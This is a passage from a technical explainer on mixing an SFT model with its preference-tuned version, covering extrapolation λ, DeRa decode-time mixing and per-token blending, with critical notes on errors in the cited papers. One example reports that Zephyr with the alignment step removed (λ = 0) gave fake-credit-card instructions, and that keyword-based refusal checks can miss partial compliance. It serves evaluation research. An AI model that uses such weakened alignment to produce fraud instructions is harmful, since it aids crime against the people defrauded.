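They trained the same SFT model with DPO on different shares of a preference dataset and found the best α for each. If the length of the step matters, a larger λ should work for models that moved less during training. The last column gives each extrapolated model's estimated distance from the SFT model, where the full DPO run counts as 1 and the distance covered in training is assumed to be proportional to the amount of data.

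| Share of the data | Best λ | Estimated final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The best λ varies by a factor of 20, but the estimated distance varies by a factor of only about two. If distance instead grew with the square root of the amount of data, as in a random walk, the distances would vary by a factor of six, still much less than 20. A λ of 2 can therefore be far too large for one pair of models and too small for another. This supports step length as an explanation for Gemma's collapse.

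It doesn't explain why Gemma gained nothing even from a short step. Zheng and colleagues point out that extrapolation helps only if the desired quality is still improving when training ends. Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score had almost levelled off, rising only from 76.2% at λ = 0.9 to 77.1% in the tuned model. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from λ = 0.4 onward, so a step of any length in the same direction could gain little.

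The direction matters in other cases too. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the base version of Mistral-7B past its instruction-tuned version, the reward fell. They suggest that training a base model to follow instructions doesn't move it steadily towards answers people prefer. This step may also have been longer, so the experiment can't show whether its direction or its length lowered the reward. A clearer comparison used the same SFT model and a fifth of the preference data. Training with a higher learning rate or for more passes raised the reward, but extrapolating from the ordinary run raised it further. Zheng and colleagues think that the model learned accidental features of the data during longer training, such as the greater length of preferred answers.

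Step length therefore probably explains much of the collapse, while the direction determines whether a short step helps. A proper test would require measuring the distances and extrapolating both kinds of pair by the same amount. The question hardly matters for recovering calibration, because extrapolation moves away from the base model.

### Mixing outputs instead of weights

A developer can also leave both models as they are and combine their scores each time they choose a token. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this DeRa. If h_earlier and h_later are the two models' lists of scores for every possible next token, DeRa samples the next token from

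softmax[(1 − λ) · h_earlier + λ · h_later]

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. Both models then read the chosen token and score the next one.

DeRa directly performs the mixing that weight averaging only approximates. For an ideal RLHF model, the mixture corresponds to training with a penalty of β/λ. This match is exact for whole answers, but DeRa is approximate because it mixes one token at a time. An exact calculation would take too long, since it would have to add up the possible continuations of every token.

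Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models with different penalties. They used a small model that summarized Reddit posts, tried λ from 0.5 to 10, and had Google's PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong. They also tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to the summaries people preferred, and on this measure the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as λ grew.

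DeRa runs two models, which takes about twice the time and memory of running one, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it as a preview before retraining. They tried this with Zephyr-7B, testing λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The original model, at λ = 1, scored close to the best, but λ = 0.5 scored almost as well and seemed likely to keep more of the SFT model's skills. They then trained a new model with twice the penalty. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, but did better overall on general benchmarks, partly because it kept more of its mathematical ability.

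Liu and colleagues also averaged the weights of the two Zephyr models, which did worse on MT-Bench than mixing their outputs. By the Taylor argument, the two methods should give nearly equal results when the models are close enough together, so the error it leaves out seems to matter here. A value of λ can therefore look better when tested with DeRa than it will be after averaging.

To choose λ for a weight average, building the mixtures and testing them directly takes less compute than using DeRa and is more accurate. DeRa is more useful when a developer wants to retrain, or to use a different λ for each user or task. It can also help diagnose a bad result. If the weight average fails at some λ but DeRa works well there, the averaging is the problem. If both fail, that λ probably doesn't suit the pair of models. DeRa requires the two models to have the same vocabulary, and chat markers that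 the base model never learned can cause trouble for it too.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows why refusal tests should check for partial as well as complete compliance. They asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, it gave instructions. At λ = 1/6, it said that it didn't condone crime but then offered a general overview. At λ = 1, it strongly advised against the idea, and at λ = 10, its warnings started to lose coherence. A program that looks for disapproving phrases could count the answer at λ = 1/6 as a refusal.

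#### Training one model on the mixed outputs

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to imitate the mixed outputs of two, which avoids having to run both. They combined a small reasoning model with a version that other researchers had improved by reinforcement learning. After 200 training steps on mixtures at λ = 1.5, the new model used slightly fewer tokens than the improved version and solved 41.3% of the problems on the AIME24 mathematics competition, compared with 37.5%. At λ = 10 it used even fewer tokens but solved only 29.6%. This method loses the main advantage of averaging, which is that it needs no training.

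They also tested DeRa at λ = 2 with SFT and DPO versions of larger models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 20.2% for DPO to 28.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 25.2% to 36.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. It did worse than DPO with two smaller models, but the paper reports identical AlpacaEval scores for both models, so at least one pair of figures may be a copying error.

#### Choosing the share at every token

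Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, let the share change from one token to the next. Their method, BlendIn, uses a small tuned model to guide a larger base model. If the base model gives its favourite token a probability of at least 0.4, it continues alone. Otherwise BlendIn averages the two models' probabilities, giving the tuned model a share of

λ_t = p_tuned / (p_base + p_tuned) + 0.1 · p_base(w)

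up to a maximum of 1. Here p_base and p_tuned are the probabilities that the models give to their own favourite tokens, and p_base(w) is the probability that the base model gives to the tuned model's favourite. If these are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the tuned model's share is 0.75 + 0.02 = 0.77.

The paper reports gains of up to 50% over an earlier method that takes the tuned model's token whenever the base model is unsure. The 50% figure comes from a 100-question test, where the score rose from 10% to 15%. On full test sets, the gains were between 0 and 4% and often too small to distinguish from chance. The paper also gives two different full-test scores on GSM8K, 29% and 12%, for the same pair of models with the default settings.

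BlendIn is meant to make a base model behave more like a tuned one, whereas averaging with a base model is meant to recover what tuning removed. Gan and colleagues use confidence as a sign of reliability, so if the tuned model is overconfident, their rule gives it a larger share where the base model is unsure. To restore calibration, a developer would need a rule that corrects for this overconfidence, or a fixed λ.
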